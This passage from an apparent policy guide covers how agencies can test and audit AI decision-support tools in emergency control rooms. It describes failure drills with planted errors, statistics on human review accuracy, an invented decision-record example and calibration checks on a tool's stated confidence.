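| AI missing | Switch the tool off, or freeze its screen on old readings | How long staff take to notice and to start the older method |
| AI late | Deliver the suggestion in the ninth minute of ten | Whether staff wait for it, or reopen a decision they can no longer change |

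Exercises need to include some rounds in which the AI is right. If it made a mistake in every round, staff would learn to reject whatever it suggested, because doing so would earn them a perfect score.

Organisers can base the planted mistakes on *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a 2025 paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which raises questions about a system's scope, its data and the role of human judgement. For scope, they can use a network layout on which nobody has tested the tool. For data, they can feed the tool readings from a sensor stuck at a normal value. For judgement, they can show a confident, well-written recommendation that contradicts the readings on the next screen.

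Suppose operators catch 7 of 10 wrong suggestions and reject 2 of 20 right ones. By the earlier formula for when a human check helps, their review improves accuracy as long as the AI is right less than 87.5% of the time. But with only thirty rounds, the true share of mistakes caught could be anywhere from 35% to 93%, and the share of good suggestions rejected from 1% to 32%. The accuracy below which review helps could therefore be as low as about 52%, if both shares were at their worst, or as high as nearly 99%, if both were at their best.

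The exercise is therefore a weak measurement, at least in its first few years. It is much better at finding particular faults that an agency can fix after seeing them once, such as a frozen screen that nobody notices or a fallback procedure that only one person on the shift remembers.

Data from an exercise can reach live screens, as training data did at the American warning centre in 1979, so organisers should run exercises on separate equipment. Staff who know a drill is under way will be more suspicious than usual, so they will probably catch a larger share of mistakes than they would on an ordinary night.

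### What to write down at the time

After a real emergency, people remember the suggestion that turned out well, and the model may have changed before anybody investigates. Staff therefore need to record each important decision as they make it. Here is an invented example from a control room.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | Grid readings at 14:02; no data from one substation |
| Model version | Version 3.2, with its settings and instructions |
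| Suggestion, 14:04 | Disconnect 400 MW in the northern district |
| Stated confidence | 90% that a line will otherwise overload within 20 minutes |
| Human choice | At 14:03, before seeing the suggestion: wait. At 14:09: disconnect |
| Reason | A second line was close to its limit |

Software can fill in the whole record except the human choice and the reason for it, which take the operator a few seconds each. The DECIDE workshop suggested that decision-makers also record their assumptions, their constraints and what they did not know. Those deciding on an oil release have time to record these fully.

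The saved input is the most valuable entry because engineers can run the 14:02 readings through an exact solver the next day and get a reasonable estimate of whether the line would have overloaded.

Agencies shouldn't assume that somebody will keep these records by default. Guidance from August 2026 offers no single rule on what to preserve (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*), so an agency has to decide for itself that the decision record is an official one. It also has to set aside time for the review, which DOE never did for its 2022 oil release.

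### What twenty records can show

Suppose an agency has twenty records in which the AI system stated 90% confidence and staff later established whether it was right. A well-calibrated system would be wrong about twice. It would be wrong five or more times in only 4% of such sets, so five or more errors are a reasonable signal of overconfidence. The next table gives the chance of seeing that many errors.

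| True share of right suggestions | Chance of five or more errors in twenty |
|---|---|
| 90%, as stated | 4% |
| 80% | 37% |
| 70% | 76% |
| 60% | 95% |

Twenty records are usually enough to show that a system is badly overconfident. They will probably not be enough if the system reports 90% confidence but is right 80% of the time, which means it makes twice as many mistakes as its stated confidence implies. A four-in-five chance of detecting that would take about 80 records.

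Low probabilities are much harder to check. If the system gave each of twenty events a 1% chance, seeing none of them happen would be consistent with good calibration, but it would also occur 36% of the time if the true chance were 5%, and 12% of the time if it were 10%. Seeing two of them happen would be evidence that the estimates were too low, since two or more would happen less than 2% of the time if the true chance were 1%.

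These figures apply only if the twenty cases are independent, not twenty alarms from one storm, and all involve the same version of the model. If the supplier updated the model after the tenth record, the agency has two sets of ten records. Staff also have to record every important suggestion, because a file of only memorable mistakes will make any system look bad.

Comparing the system with its users is no easier. Suppose the operator's first choice and the AI's suggestion differed in six of the twenty cases, and the AI was right in five of those six. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen 22% of the time.

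Reviewers can still learn much from the records about how people use the system. If its stated confidence was 90% on calm days and in storms alike, the number probably isn't responding to conditions, and operators should stop relying on it. If operators accepted all twenty suggestions within five seconds, they can't have reviewed the data independently. Under OPM's test, the AI was then a principal basis for their decisions, even if the agency had classified it as advisory.
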